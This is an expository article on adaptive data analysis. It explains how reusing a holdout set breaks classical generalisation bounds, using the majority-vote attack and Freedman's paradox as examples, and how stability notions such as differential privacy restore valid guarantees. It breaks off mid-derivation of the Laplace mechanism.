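# Adaptive reuse of a dataset: how it breaks generalisation guarantees and how composable stability restores them

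## Samples, queries and the guarantee that holds when questions are fixed first

Adaptive data analysis is the area of statistics and theoretical computer science that studies repeated use of one dataset when the results of earlier analyses influence the choice of later ones. The usual guarantees, such as confidence intervals and significance levels, do not cover this situation because they assume that the analyst chose the question before seeing the data. Researchers seldom work that way. They plot the data, drop a few variables, fit a model, look at its score and fit another. A second research group may then start from the published results and reuse the same data.

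Two papers from 2014 and 2015 began the formal study of the problem. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman, Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Aaron Roth, gave the first general algorithms that provably keep answers valid when a dataset is reused. In *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014), Hardt and Ullman proved limits on what any efficient algorithm can do. They credit Roth with raising the problem at a workshop on differential privacy, a method for protecting individual records in a dataset. Privacy research later supplied most of the tools.

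### Populations, samples and statistical queries

The *population* is an unknown probability distribution P over possible data points. For a classifier that labels photographs, a data point is a photograph together with its correct label, and the population is the distribution that produces these pairs. The *sample*, written x, consists of n data points x₁, …, xₙ, each drawn independently from P. The analyst wants to learn about P using only x as evidence.

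A *statistical query* is a question about the population average of a function q that gives every data point a value between 0 and 1. The correct answer is written q(P). The obvious estimate is the sample average, q(x) = (q(x₁) + … + q(xₙ))/n.

The accuracy of a classifier is a query of this kind. Let q equal 1 on photographs that the classifier labels correctly and 0 on the others. Then q(P) is the chance that it labels a new photograph correctly, and q(x) is its accuracy on the sample. If the sample has 10,000 photographs and the classifier labels 8,700 of them correctly, q(x) is 0.87. We want to know whether q(P) is also about 0.87, but we can't observe q(P) directly.

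In machine learning, this sample is usually a *holdout set*, data that the developers keep out of training and use to check results. A learning algorithm picks its classifier to do well on the training data, so a high score there proves little. It picks the classifier independently of the holdout set, so the score on that set is a fair estimate of its performance on new data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that this independence makes it possible to put a valid confidence interval around the score. They add that in practice people rarely use a holdout set only once.

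Statistical queries cover a good deal of what analysts do. The prevalence of a disease is a statistical query, and so is average age, once ages are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Variance can be computed from two queries, one for the mean of a quantity and one for the mean of its square. The computer scientist Michael Kearns introduced the statistical-query model in 1993 to study learning algorithms that access data only through such averages, and Hardt and Ullman note that almost all natural machine learning algorithms can run in this form.

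The *analyst* is whoever or whatever chooses the queries, such as a scientist, a research community, or a program that tunes settings automatically. The *mechanism* is the algorithm that holds the sample and answers the queries. It is usually a few lines of code that return the sample average, and most people would not think of it as separate from the analyst. Separating the two makes it possible to ask whether another way of answering would be better.

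### The bound for one query and for many

Suppose a team fixes one classifier before anyone collects the holdout set. Each photograph then contributes a 1 or a 0, the contributions are independent of one another, and each has expected value q(P). Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits how often the average of n such numbers strays from its expected value by more than a tolerance α:

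Pr[ |q(x) − q(P)| > α ] ≤ 2·exp(−2α²n)

The probability is over the draw of the sample. With 10,000 photographs and a tolerance of two percentage points (α = 0.02), the right-hand side is 2·exp(−8), or about 1 in 1,500.

Now let the team fix k classifiers in advance and score all of them on the same holdout set. The union bound is the elementary fact that the chance of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their separate chances. Applied to the k events "the score of classifier j is off by more than α", it gives

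Pr[ some score is off by more than α ] ≤ 2k·exp(−2α²n)

Nikolov and Lucas (2018), in *Adaptive Data Analysis via DP*, a set of lecture notes, take the last step. Require the right-hand side to be at most β, the probability of failure that the team can tolerate, and solve for n:

n ≥ ln(2k/β) / (2α²)

Up to constants, n ≈ log(k/β)/α². Solving for the error instead gives α = √( ln(2k/β) / (2n) ), which is more useful when the dataset already exists.

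If n = 10,000, k = 1,000 and β = 0.05, then 2k/β is 40,000, and its natural logarithm is about 10.6. Dividing by 2n = 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.023. So with probability at least 95%, all thousand holdout scores are simultaneously within about 2.3 percentage points of the true accuracies. The tolerance would be 1.4 points for a single classifier and 3.0 for a million. It grows slowly with the number of classifiers, but halving it takes four times as much data.

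Classical statistics uses the same calculation in the Bonferroni correction, which holds each of k tests to a failure probability of β/k so that the total stays below β. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, identify the log k in the sample size with this correction. They also note that, in general, about log(k)/α² data points are necessary even for queries fixed in advance, so no other method could improve much on the sample average. This rate is still the benchmark for adaptive queries. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (2026), for example, aims to keep the logarithmic dependence on k when queries are adaptive, and needs extra assumptions about the population to do so.

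### The step that needs independence

The derivation uses independence in two places. First, the data points must be independent of one another. Without that, even a single fixed question can be impossible to answer accurately. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) gives an example. One data source returns n copies of 1/2 with probability 1/2 and n copies of 0 otherwise, so its true mean is 1/4. A second source returns ones in place of the zeros, so its true mean is 3/4. Someone who receives n copies of 1/2 cannot tell which source produced them, however large n is.

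Careful sampling can ensure that. The *query* must also be independent of the sample, and reuse breaks this requirement however well the data were collected. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the numbers q(x₁), …, q(xₙ) only if they are independent and each has expected value q(P). Both conditions hold when the analyst chose q without knowing x. If the analyst built q from earlier answers, which came from x, then q is a function of the whole sample. Replacing x₁ could change the earlier answers, and so change q and the value q(x₂). Nikolov and Lucas point out that the terms are then no longer independent, and that the sample average may be a biased estimate of the population average.

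Adaptivity breaks the bound for the individual query. The union bound that combines these bounds still holds, because it applies to any events, dependent or not.

For any one fixed query, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that most samples represent it well. This guarantee does not extend to every query at once, and if the population is rich, any given sample is badly misleading on some queries. A query chosen without knowledge of the sample is unlikely to be one of these, but an analyst who has already learned something about the sample may choose one, deliberately or by accident.

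An analyst can sometimes look at the results without voiding the guarantee. Suppose a lab trains 1,000 classifiers on separate training data, scores them all on the holdout set and reports only the best. The choice depends on the holdout set, but the margin of 2.3 points still applies to the winner because the bound covered all 1,000 classifiers at once. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech (2017) use this argument to justify picking the classifier with the lowest error on the sample. The guarantee can even cover an infinite collection of classifiers if the collection is simple enough by a suitable measure, such as VC dimension. Dwork and colleagues observe that with enough data for the entire collection, it doesn't matter whether the analyst chooses adaptively within it.

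If the lab uses the thousand scores to design a 1,001st classifier, say by combining the classifiers that did best, the thousand-fold union bound does not apply to the new classifier because it was not on the list. Its holdout score can be far too high.

### The accuracy game

To prove anything about adaptive queries one needs an exact description of who knows what, and when. The field uses a game between the analyst and the mechanism. In the version that Bassily and colleagues give, it runs as follows:

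1. The analyst chooses a population P.
2. The mechanism receives a sample x of n independent draws from P. The analyst does not see x.
3. For each round j = 1, …, k, the analyst submits a query qⱼ and the mechanism returns an answer aⱼ. The analyst may base qⱼ on all the queries and answers so far.

The full record of queries and answers is the *transcript*. A query is *adaptive* if the analyst chose it using earlier answers from the same sample. If the analyst instead fixes all k queries before the game begins, the queries are independent of x and the bound from Hoeffding's inequality applies in full. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) counts one round of adaptivity for queries fixed in advance and k rounds for fully adaptive ones. An analyst who submits 999 fixed queries and then one that depends on their answers falls in between, with two rounds.

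A mechanism has *population accuracy* (α, β) for k adaptive queries if, against every possible analyst, the following holds with probability at least 1 − β:

|aⱼ − qⱼ(P)| ≤ α for every j from 1 to k

The probability is over the draw of the sample and any random choices by the mechanism or the analyst. The mechanism fails if even one answer falls outside the tolerance.

*Sample accuracy* compares the answers with the sample average qⱼ(x) instead of qⱼ(P). The game for this definition has no population. The analyst chooses the data points and so knows them all. As Hardt and Ullman remark in a comparison with research on privacy, the mechanism can still win trivially by returning qⱼ(x) every time, which gives zero error.

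Sample accuracy is still worth defining because it is one of two parts of the error that matters. By the triangle inequality,

|a − q(P)| ≤ |a − q(x)| + |q(x) − q(P)|

The mechanism directly controls the first term on the right, the distance between its answer and the sample average. The second term is how much the query overfits the sample, which depends on what the analyst has learned from earlier answers. Always returning the exact sample average makes the first term zero but does nothing to limit the second. Deliberately giving slightly wrong answers, for instance by adding the random noise used in differential privacy, can be better if it keeps later queries from overfitting the sample.

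The analyst in the game chooses the population, and so may know it perfectly, and the literature openly treats the analyst as an adversary trying to make the mechanism fail. No scientist is in that position, and few want the mechanism to fail. Rapoport and colleagues and Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, explain that the game is set up this way to get guarantees for the worst case. The alternative would be a realistic model of how analysts pick their next question, and it is hard to see where one would come from. Nobody can specify in advance what people will try in, for example, the data science competitions that Hardt and Ullman mention, where hundreds of people repeatedly test their entries on the same data.

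Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, stresses that the definition assumes little, since the analyst may select queries in any way that depends on the data only through the mechanism's answers. This condition holds for a competition whose organisers keep the test set on their own server, but not for a public dataset that the analyst has already downloaded and looked through.

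A guarantee that holds against a worst-case analyst also covers careless and honest ones. An impossibility proof is less relevant to everyday work, because the analyst who defeats the mechanism may know the full population and ask questions that no scientist would think of.

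## How a few adaptive questions produce false accuracy

An analyst can get a falsely high score on a holdout set without knowing anything about the population. The clearest demonstration is the majority-vote attack, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt used against the leaderboards of machine learning competitions. Smith recounts that a competitor can do well on these leaderboards using only their feedback, without consulting the training data.

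### The majority-vote attack

Suppose that every photograph carries one of two labels and that a fair coin decided each label. Nothing in a photograph then helps to predict its label, so every classifier has a true accuracy of exactly 50%. The mechanism holds n labelled photographs and answers each query with the exact sample accuracy. The analyst's instructions are short:

1. Make k classifiers at random. Each assigns a label to every possible photograph by coin flip and keeps to it.
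2. Submit all k and read their holdout accuracies.
3. Wherever an accuracy is below one half, swap that classifier's two labels. A score of 49.3% becomes 50.7%.
4. Build a new classifier that gives each photograph the label that most of the k classifiers favour, and submit it.

A random classifier gets each holdout photograph right with probability 1/2. Its score therefore has mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/(2√n), and for large n it closely follows a normal distribution. A normal variable lies, on average, √(2/π) standard deviations away from its mean. Swapping turns every shortfall into a gain, so the k classifiers now have an average holdout accuracy of 1/2 + γ, where

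γ = √(2/π) · 1/(2√n) = 1/√(2πn)

With n = 10,000, γ is 0.4 percentage points.

The number of votes for a holdout photograph's correct label is easy to analyse because, given the reported accuracies, the k votes on that photograph are independent, and each is right with probability equal to that classifier's accuracy. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves this result, which follows from symmetry. If a random classifier got 5,040 of the 10,000 photographs right, those could equally well be any 5,040 of them, so it got this particular one right with probability 0.504.

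The number of correct votes thus has mean k/2 + kγ and a standard deviation very close to √k/2. The majority is right when this number exceeds k/2, a threshold that lies 2γ√k standard deviations below the mean. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. The holdout accuracy of the vote is then about

Φ(2γ√k) = Φ( √(2k/(πn)) ) ≈ 1/2 + √(k/n)/π

The last step uses Φ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/√(2π), which holds for small z. On new photographs the vote, like every other classifier, is right half the time, because a fresh coin flip decides each label.

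With 10,000 photographs and 1,000 random classifiers, the vote scores about 60%. The table shows the score for other numbers of classifiers, k, next to the 95% confidence margin of error that Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give for k classifiers fixed in advance.

| Random classifiers (k) | Holdout score of the vote | True accuracy | Margin for k fixed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.2% | 50% | 2.0 points |
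| 1,000 | 60.0% | 50% | 2.3 points |
| 10,000 | 78.8% | 50% | 2.5 points |
| 50,000 | 96.3% | 50% | 2.7 points |

The first thousand questions were fixed in advance, so the margin of 2.3 points covers their scores. Only the 1,001st score was wrong, by about 10 points, or twenty standard deviations of a single score. Each earlier score gave the analyst a little information about all 10,000 labels, and the vote combined it. The attack took only two rounds of adaptivity.

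To keep the excess below a tolerance α against this one analyst, n must be at least k/(π²α²). At a tolerance of two percentage points, a thousand classifiers require about 253,000 photographs, compared with 13,000 for a fixed list. A million classifiers require 253 million, compared with 22,000. So a mechanism that returns exact sample averages needs n to grow in proportion to k. Bassily and colleagues state the general requirement as roughly k/α² data points, exponentially more than the log(k)/α² that suffices for fixed questions.

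Ordinary feature selection also produces this false accuracy. Smith describes an analyst who tests each feature as a predictor of the label, drops those that do worse than chance and lets the rest vote. Dropping these features instead of reversing their predictions halves the number of votes, which shrinks the excess by a factor of about √2, but the excess still grows with √(k/n).

An analyst can also do better than a plain majority by weighting the votes. Feldman and colleagues derive the best way to combine random queries when the analyst labels each photograph separately. It is in effect the combination rule of AdaBoost, a standard algorithm for merging weak classifiers into a strong one. In the example, this weighting would raise the score from 60% to about 62%. A well-meaning engineer who merges the models that did best on the holdout set is doing something close to this.

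Rounding the scores does not help much either. Sorrell (2026), in *Overfitting with SQs*, a set of lecture notes on statistical queries, observes that the argument still holds if the mechanism adds noise that is small compared with 1/√n. In the example, 1/√n is one percentage point, so a leaderboard that rounds to a tenth of a point is still vulnerable. Larger noise stops this analyst, but Hardt and Ullman found other analysts that defeat every efficient mechanism.

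### Counting the questions that might have been asked

A union bound can cover the vote if it includes every vote that could result. Each of the k classifiers enters either as it is or with its labels swapped, so there are 2^k possible votes. The analyst could list them all before any scores come back, so each is a fixed classifier and Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. But the logarithm of 2^k is proportional to k, so the margin becomes proportional to √(k/n). For k = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the margin is 18.7 points. The guarantee is correct, and the true excess of 10 points falls within it, but the margin is eight times as wide as the one for a thousand fixed questions. Sorrell makes the same calculation for the feature-selecting analyst and concludes that listing every possible vote in advance gains nothing over asking adaptively.

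The argument extends to any analyst whose queries are classifiers. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) arranges the possible conversations as a tree. The analyst's first query is the root. Its answer must be one of the n + 1 values 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, and each value leads to the query the analyst would ask next. The tree depends on how the analyst reacts to answers and not on the sample, so it is fixed before anyone draws the data. A union bound over the whole tree therefore covers every possible conversation.

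The tree of possible questions grows exponentially with the number of queries. When n = 10,000, two queries make for 10,002 possible questions, and three make for about 100 million. The margin depends on the logarithm of this number, so with three queries it is still only 3.3 points. With k queries there can be as many as (n + 1)^k questions, and the margin grows like √(k·log(n+1)/n). At a thousand queries it is 68 points, which is too wide to be useful for an accuracy. Apart from the factor log(n+1), the bound has the same form as the error caused by the majority vote, so a better proof could not make exact answers reliable in the worst case.

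The tree has only n + 1 branches at each node because an accuracy is a count divided by n. The answer to a statistical query can be any value between 0 and 1, so one exact answer may reveal the whole dataset. In Sorrell's example, each data point x is a positive integer, and the analyst first asks for the average of 2^(−x). If no integer occurs twice, the binary digits of n times the answer show exactly which integers are in the sample. The second query has the value 1 on those integers and 0 on all others. Its sample average is 1, but its population average is close to 0 if the population is spread over many more integers than n. Smith concedes that the first query looks contrived, but uses the case to show that overfitting is made possible by what the analyst learns about the dataset.

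### Freedman's paradox

Statisticians knew a version of this problem long before computer scientists defined it. In 1983 David Freedman published a simulation of a common routine: screening variables, then fitting a regression to those that pass. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with independent random numbers and treated one column as the response and the other 50 as predictors, so no predictor had any real relationship to the response. He regressed the response on all 50 predictors, kept those that were significant at the lenient 25% level, and ran a second regression with only those on the same 100 rows.

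Freedman did this ten times. The blogger Alexej (2017), in *Freedman’s paradox*, repeated it a thousand times. In the first regression, the F-test, which asks whether the predictors jointly explain more than chance would, gave an average p-value of 0.50, as it should for pure noise. In the second, the average p-value was 0.011, and the average F statistic rose from 1.05 to 3.28. R², the share of the variation in the response that the regression explained, fell only from 0.50 to 0.31. A quarter of the 50 noise predictors is about 12, and 12 chosen beforehand would explain only about 12% of the variation in 100 rows. The second p-value is so low because the F-test assumes that the analyst chose the surviving predictors beforehand.

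Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman’s paradox*, measured how selecting predictors affects confidence intervals. They ran a standard stepwise procedure on 40 rows and 20 noise predictors, with a significance threshold of 0.15 for adding and removing predictors. For the predictors that remained, nominal 95% intervals contained the true coefficient of zero only 41.9% of the time. They note that with a threshold of 0.05, coverage would be zero, since the procedure then retains a predictor only when its interval excludes zero. When they gave one predictor a weak true coefficient of 0.05, its average estimate in the runs that selected it was 0.168, because the procedure selected it mainly when the sample happened to exaggerate its effect.

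In terms of the accuracy game, the analyst gets 50 answers from the first regression and uses them to build the question for the second. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues remark in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that people do not usually see Freedman's paradox as a case of adaptivity. They later adapted Freedman's design for an experiment with a holdout set.

### One analysis can be adaptive

Freedman's analyst runs two regressions, but Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that an analysis can be adaptive even if the researcher runs only one test. A researcher may look at the data, make sensible decisions about exclusions, coding and subgroups, and then run a test that they would not have chosen if the data had been different. Gelman and Loken distinguish this from fishing, in which a researcher runs many tests and reports the best, and complain that researchers accused of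 adaptive testing tend to defend themselves against the charge of fishing instead.

Their invented example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a mathematics problem depending on whether it concerns health care or the military. The theory predicts that context matters. It would fit a pattern among men only, because men might be more ideological, or among women only, because women might be more sensitive to context. Suppose that neither sex has any real effect, and that the researcher tests whichever sex shows the stronger pattern in the data, at the 5% level. The researcher runs only one test, but it is significant whenever a test of either sex would have been. If the groups are independent, the chance of that is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%, and a real study involves many more such choices.

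Gelman and Loken find the same pattern in published work. Petersen and colleagues studied men's upper-body strength and their support for redistributing wealth, and expected the link between the two to depend on socioeconomic status. Among American subjects, this dependence was not significant on the scale used in the Danish study. It became significant after the researchers removed two questions that seemed unreliable in an American context. Gelman and Loken grant that this decision may make perfect sense, but point out that it depended on the data.

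A harder case is Bem's 2011 paper on extrasensory perception, which reported that students could anticipate the position of erotic images but not of others. Bem and his co-authors replied to critics that the hypothesis came from earlier research and that they had not explored the data to find it. Gelman and Loken accept this account of the motives but argue that many statistical results would have fit the hypothesis. If the students had done significantly worse than chance on erotic images, the theory that arousal precedes the image could have explained that too.

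A p-value is defined by what the procedure would do on other datasets, so it depends on the analyses the researcher would have chosen for those datasets, even though they never ran them. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, gives the example of someone who transforms a variable because it is skewed in this sample but would have left it alone in another. The researcher follows only one path through the tree of possible questions, but a valid bound has to cover all of them. Gelman and Loken write that this multiplicity would not be a huge problem with large effects, large samples and precise measurements, but their examples have none of these.

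### What the ordinary remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to draw a fresh sample for every query, so that the bound for fixed questions applies again. To keep a thousand answers within two percentage points at 95% confidence, the analyst needs about 13,000 new photographs for each query, or 13 million in all.

Splitting a fixed sample into k parts also gives each query fresh data, but less of it. With 10,000 photographs and a thousand queries, each query gets ten photographs and the margin is 73 points. Smith gives the error of data splitting as proportional to √(k·log(k)/n), so in the worst case splitting is no better than answering every query from the full sample. It works well when there are few rounds of adaptivity. The majority-vote analyst could score the thousand random classifiers on one half of the data and their majority vote on the other, and all 1,001 scores would be accurate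 to within 3.3 points. But the analyst has to know where the rounds begin and end, and Smith points out that groups sharing a dataset would have to agree on how to split it. Some samples may also be too small to split. Half of Freedman's table is 50 rows, and a regression with 50 predictors fits 50 rows perfectly, leaving no residual variation from which to compute significance.

Preregistration means writing down the analysis before seeing the data. It uses up no data and fully restores the classical guarantee, but the analyst must ignore whatever the data suggest along the way. The plan must specify the question itself, not only a rule for finding one. If Freedman had preregistered his exact two-step procedure, the second F-test would have been just as wrong. It is also too late to preregister once a group has taken its hypothesis from someone else's results on the same data. Rubin compares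 preregistration with adjusting the significance threshold, rerunning the analysis under alternative choices, and abandoning the framework of fixed long-run error rates.

Cross-validation divides the data into, say, ten parts, trains on nine and scores on the tenth, then repeats this until each part has been scored once and averages the results. It makes good use of scarce data when judging one training procedure, but it doesn't stop the majority-vote attack. Random classifiers need no training, so their cross-validated accuracy is their accuracy on the whole sample, and the analyst can choose among them and take the vote as before. Cross-validation catches the attack only if the choosing and voting are also repeated inside the loop, using nine parts each time, so that the tenth doesn't influence the vote. The entire procedure must then be a program that can run ten times, which rules out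 choices made by a researcher who has already looked at all the data.

Corrections for multiple tests, such as the Bonferroni correction or control of the false discovery rate (the expected share of false findings among those reported), reduce precision only a little when the list of tests is fixed before the data are collected. Dwork and colleagues stress that these methods do not apply when earlier results shape the list. An adaptive analyst would have to correct for every question in the tree, which again gives margins of 18.7 and 68 points.

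The last remedy restricts the analyst to a collection of classifiers with a small VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the collection can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is d, the error over the collection is at most about √(d/n), up to constants and logarithms. The bound applies only to classifiers in the collection, and combining classifiers from a simple collection usually produces one outside it. The restriction is severe for modern models. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes that common neural network architectures can produce any of the 2ⁿ possible labellings of n data points. Their VC dimension is therefore at least n, and the bound guarantees nothing.

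Statisticians have also designed corrections for particular sequences of steps. For variable selection, Lukacs and colleagues propose fitting every possible regression and averaging the results, with more weight on the models that the data support. In their simulation, averaging brought the coverage of 95% intervals back to about 95%. The method needed 1,048,576 regressions for each dataset with 20 predictors, and they did not try Freedman's 50 predictors because that would have taken too much computing. Dwork and colleagues observe in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that most methods of this kind handle a single round of adaptivity and one specific form of inference. They knew of no earlier general method that allowed many rounds and left the analyst free to choose the procedures.

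## Which kinds of stability survive a chain of adaptive steps

The later steps of an adaptive analysis are not known in advance, so a general method needs a condition that each step can meet on its own and that then holds for the whole chain. Stability, which learning theorists studied long before adaptive queries, is a natural candidate. An algorithm is *stable* if changing one data point barely changes its result, and stable algorithms do not overfit. But "barely changes" can be defined in several ways, and under the oldest definition, the stability of each step does not guarantee the stability of even a two-step chain.

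### Uniform stability and a single run

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, studied algorithms that learn a predictor from a sample. A loss function, with values between 0 and 1 here, measures how wrong the predictor is on a data point. The algorithm has *uniform stability* s if removing any one point from any sample changes the loss by at most s on every possible data point. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − β,

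population loss ≤ sample loss + 2s + (4ns + 1)·√( ln(1/β) / (2n) )

The proof swaps a training point for a fresh one. The swap hardly changes the predictor, so its loss on a training point must be close to its loss on a fresh one.

The bound is useful when s shrinks like 1/n. With n = 10,000, s = 1/n and β = 0.05, the population loss exceeds the sample loss by at most 6.1 percentage points. The bound does not depend on the number of predictors the algorithm could have produced, so it can apply even where the VC dimension is infinite.

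Many standard methods qualify. If a method minimises the average loss plus λ times the squared size of the model, the penalty limits how far any single point can move the model, and s is at most a constant divided by λn. Methods that only minimise the error on the sample generally do not qualify. Uniform stability also does not work directly for a classifier that scores 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one, because s is 1 if changing one point can alter any prediction and 0 otherwise. Bousquet and Elisseeff get round this by using a smoother loss.

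### What goes wrong at the second step

The exact sample average is very stable. It can be treated as a predictor that predicts the same number for every data point, and its loss is the distance between that number and the true value. Removing one of n points moves the average by at most 1/n, so s is at most 1/n.

Suppose two samples of 10,000 photographs differ in one photograph, and a classifier gets 8,700 right on one sample and 8,701 on the other. The scores, 0.8700 and 0.8701, are the same for most purposes, but anyone who has both samples and sees one of the scores can tell with certainty which sample produced it.

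A later step can turn this tiny difference into a large one. Suppose the analyst next predicts 1 for every photograph if the number of correct labels was even and 0 if it was odd. Changing one photograph can now flip every prediction. The two steps together have s = 1, so the bound gives no useful guarantee, even though the second step did not access the data.

This rule does little harm because it can only produce two predictors, but the majority vote overfits by 10 points even though each of the thousand scores that go into it has stability 1/n. Smith attributes the problem to the analyst, who in an adaptive setting "ends up being part of the mechanism". Making the mechanism's own steps stable helps little if the analyst's reasoning between them can destroy that stability.

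Cummings, Ligett and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Learning with Robust Generalization Guarantees*, trace the weakness to how the classical definitions measure change. These definitions use a distance between outputs, such as the gap between two numbers or two losses, which arbitrary further computation can increase without limit.

### Generalisation that later analysis cannot undo

Requiring ordinary generalisation instead of stability does not protect later adaptive steps from overfitting. Ordinary generalisation means only that the predictor an algorithm outputs performs about as well on the population as on the sample. Cummings and colleagues observe that an algorithm can meet this requirement and still write its whole training set into the predictor, for example in the far decimal places of the parameters. An analyst could then read the data back and build a query that overfits completely.

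They therefore define *robust generalisation*. An adversary sees the output of the algorithm, but not the sample, and names any query q. The algorithm is robustly generalising, with error α and failure probability β, if for every population and every adversary

Pr[ |q(x) − q(P)| > α ] ≤ β

Queries that overfit the sample will usually exist, but the definition requires that no adversary can find one from the output. Further computation on the output cannot break this guarantee, because the definition already allows the adversary to perform any computation.

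An algorithm can meet this condition while publishing raw data. Suppose each data point is a number with a label, and the label is 1 up to some unknown cutoff and 0 above it. A simple learner returns the largest number in the sample labelled 1. Any query an adversary builds from that number depends on only one data point, so the other n − 1 points can be used as fresh data to test it. Any of the n points could be the published one, so a union bound over n queries covers every case. For n = 10,000 and β = 0.05, the error bound is about 2.5 percentage points.

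Cummings and colleagues call an algorithm a *compression learner* if a few data points determine its output. These learners also compose. If a chain of them publishes k data points in total, the error is at most about √(k·log(n/β)/n), up to constants. This bound grows with k as fast as the error of exact accuracy scores, so compression does not solve the problem of answering a thousand questions, but the guarantee degrades predictably. Cummings and colleagues also warn that algorithms which generalise robustly for other reasons may lose this property when combined.

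### Hiding a sample in its own order

In *The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization*, Nissim, Smith and colleagues (2018) study essentially the same condition under the name *post hoc generalisation*, with queries that take values from −1 to 1. For every sample size n, they construct a collection of roughly log n algorithms that each have nearly the best possible post hoc generalisation, but together reveal the entire sample when they are all run on it.

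The first algorithm publishes the opening records of the sample. They make up a tiny fraction of the whole, so publishing them is safe for the same reason as in the cutoff example. All the other algorithms are copies of a procedure called Encrypermute, which uses the order of the records as a secret key. The records are independent draws, so even someone who knows exactly which records are in the sample has no idea of their order. With its setting at m, Encrypermute does the following:

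1. It looks at the order of the first m records and encodes that order as a number r between 0 and m! − 1.
2. It encodes the next few records as another number in the same range.
3. It adds the two numbers, subtracts m! if the sum is too large, and publishes the result.

The order of 1,000 distinct records can encode about 8,500 bits. When n is 10,000, each record in this construction takes about 67 bits, so more than a hundred further records can be hidden in the order.

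Without the key, the published number is statistically independent of which records are in the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to a query based on it, just as it would to one fixed in advance. But someone who already has the first m records knows their order, and so can subtract r and read off the next batch. The longer list then serves as a longer key for the next copy of Encrypermute. Each copy lengthens the known part by a fixed percentage, so about log n copies reveal the whole sample.

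The analyst can then overfit as in Sorrell's example with the integers, using a query that is 1 on every record in the sample and −1 everywhere else. The query averages 1 on the sample, but the population is spread evenly over n⁵ possible records, so the population average is within 2/n⁴ of −1. The error is therefore almost as large as possible. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold and analysts are limited to efficient computation, Nissim and colleagues need only two algorithms, because a short key can be stretched to hide all the remaining records at once.

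Nobody would run Encrypermute in a real analysis, and Nissim and colleagues note that many algorithms with post hoc generalisation compose well. But their theorem shows that proving each step generalises, even against every possible later question, does not prove that the whole chain does.

The reason is that a guarantee of this kind holds on average over the draw of the sample and, as Dwork and colleagues point out, only when the earlier outputs are fixed independently of the data. With Encrypermute, the earlier outputs reveal the randomness that the later guarantee relies on.

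### Differential privacy as stability of the output distribution

A condition that survives a chain should hold for every sample, including one about which the analyst already knows a great deal. The algorithm then has to supply randomness of its own. Call two samples *neighbouring* if they have the same size and differ in one data point. An algorithm M is *(ε, δ)-differentially private* if for all neighbouring samples x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

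Pr[ M(x) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(x′) ∈ S ] + δ

The samples are fixed, so the probabilities here come only from M's random choices. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an event with probability 20% on one sample must have a probability between 18.1% and 22.1% on any neighbouring sample. The term δ allows rare exceptions and should be very small.

The exact average does not meet this definition for any δ below 1. In the example above, if S contains only the score 0.8700, the probability that the output is in S is 1 on one sample and 0 on its neighbour, so the inequality requires δ = 1. A deterministic algorithm can meet the definition with δ below 1 only if it returns the same output on every sample.

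Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the definition in 2006 to limit what published statistics reveal about any one person. Bassily and colleagues prefer the name *max-KL stability* in this setting, and stress that the property is useful even when the data are not about people.

For a mechanism that answers a series of queries, the definition treats the mechanism and the analyst as a single algorithm that takes a sample and outputs the whole transcript. The inequality must hold for every possible analyst.

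Cummings and colleagues show that differential privacy is strictly more demanding than robust generalisation. Any sufficiently private algorithm generalises robustly, given enough data, but the reverse fails for the cutoff problem. When the numbers can come from an infinite range, no differentially private algorithm can reliably return a good cutoff at the usual privacy levels, however much data it has, whereas the learner that publishes one data point succeeds easily. Relying on differential privacy for composition therefore makes some otherwise solvable tasks impossible.

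The same paper defines an even stricter condition, *perfect generalisation*, under which the output is nearly indistinguishable from that of a simulator with access to the population but not the sample. An early version of the paper contained a faulty proof that this condition composes adaptively. Raef Bassily and Adam Smith found the error, and later work on a related condition supplied a valid theorem.

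### Further computation cannot weaken the guarantee

*Post-processing* is any computation on an output that does not use the sample again. If M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then so is M followed by any post-processing f. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose first that f makes no random choices, and let T be any set of final results. Let S be the set of all outputs of M that f turns into a member of T. Then f(M(x)) lands in T exactly when M(x) lands in S, so

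Pr[ f(M(x)) ∈ T ] = Pr[ M(x) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(x′) ∈ S ] + δ = e^ε · Pr[ f(M(x′)) ∈ T ] + δ

If f makes random choices, we can treat it as tossing all its coins beforehand. The inequality holds for each outcome of the coins, so it also holds on average over them.

Uniform stability lacked this property. Checking whether a private answer's last digit is even, or feeding the answer into a majority vote, only regroups outputs into sets, and the definition already covers every set. The same is true of using the answer to choose the next query.

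### The Laplace and Gaussian mechanisms

The simplest way to make a sample average private is to add random noise. For a statistical query q, the averages q(x) and q(x′) on neighbouring samples differ by at most 1/n. The *Laplace mechanism* returns q(x) plus noise whose density at y is proportional to exp(−|y|/b), where the scale b sets the typical size of the noise.

For any answer a, compare its density on the two samples:

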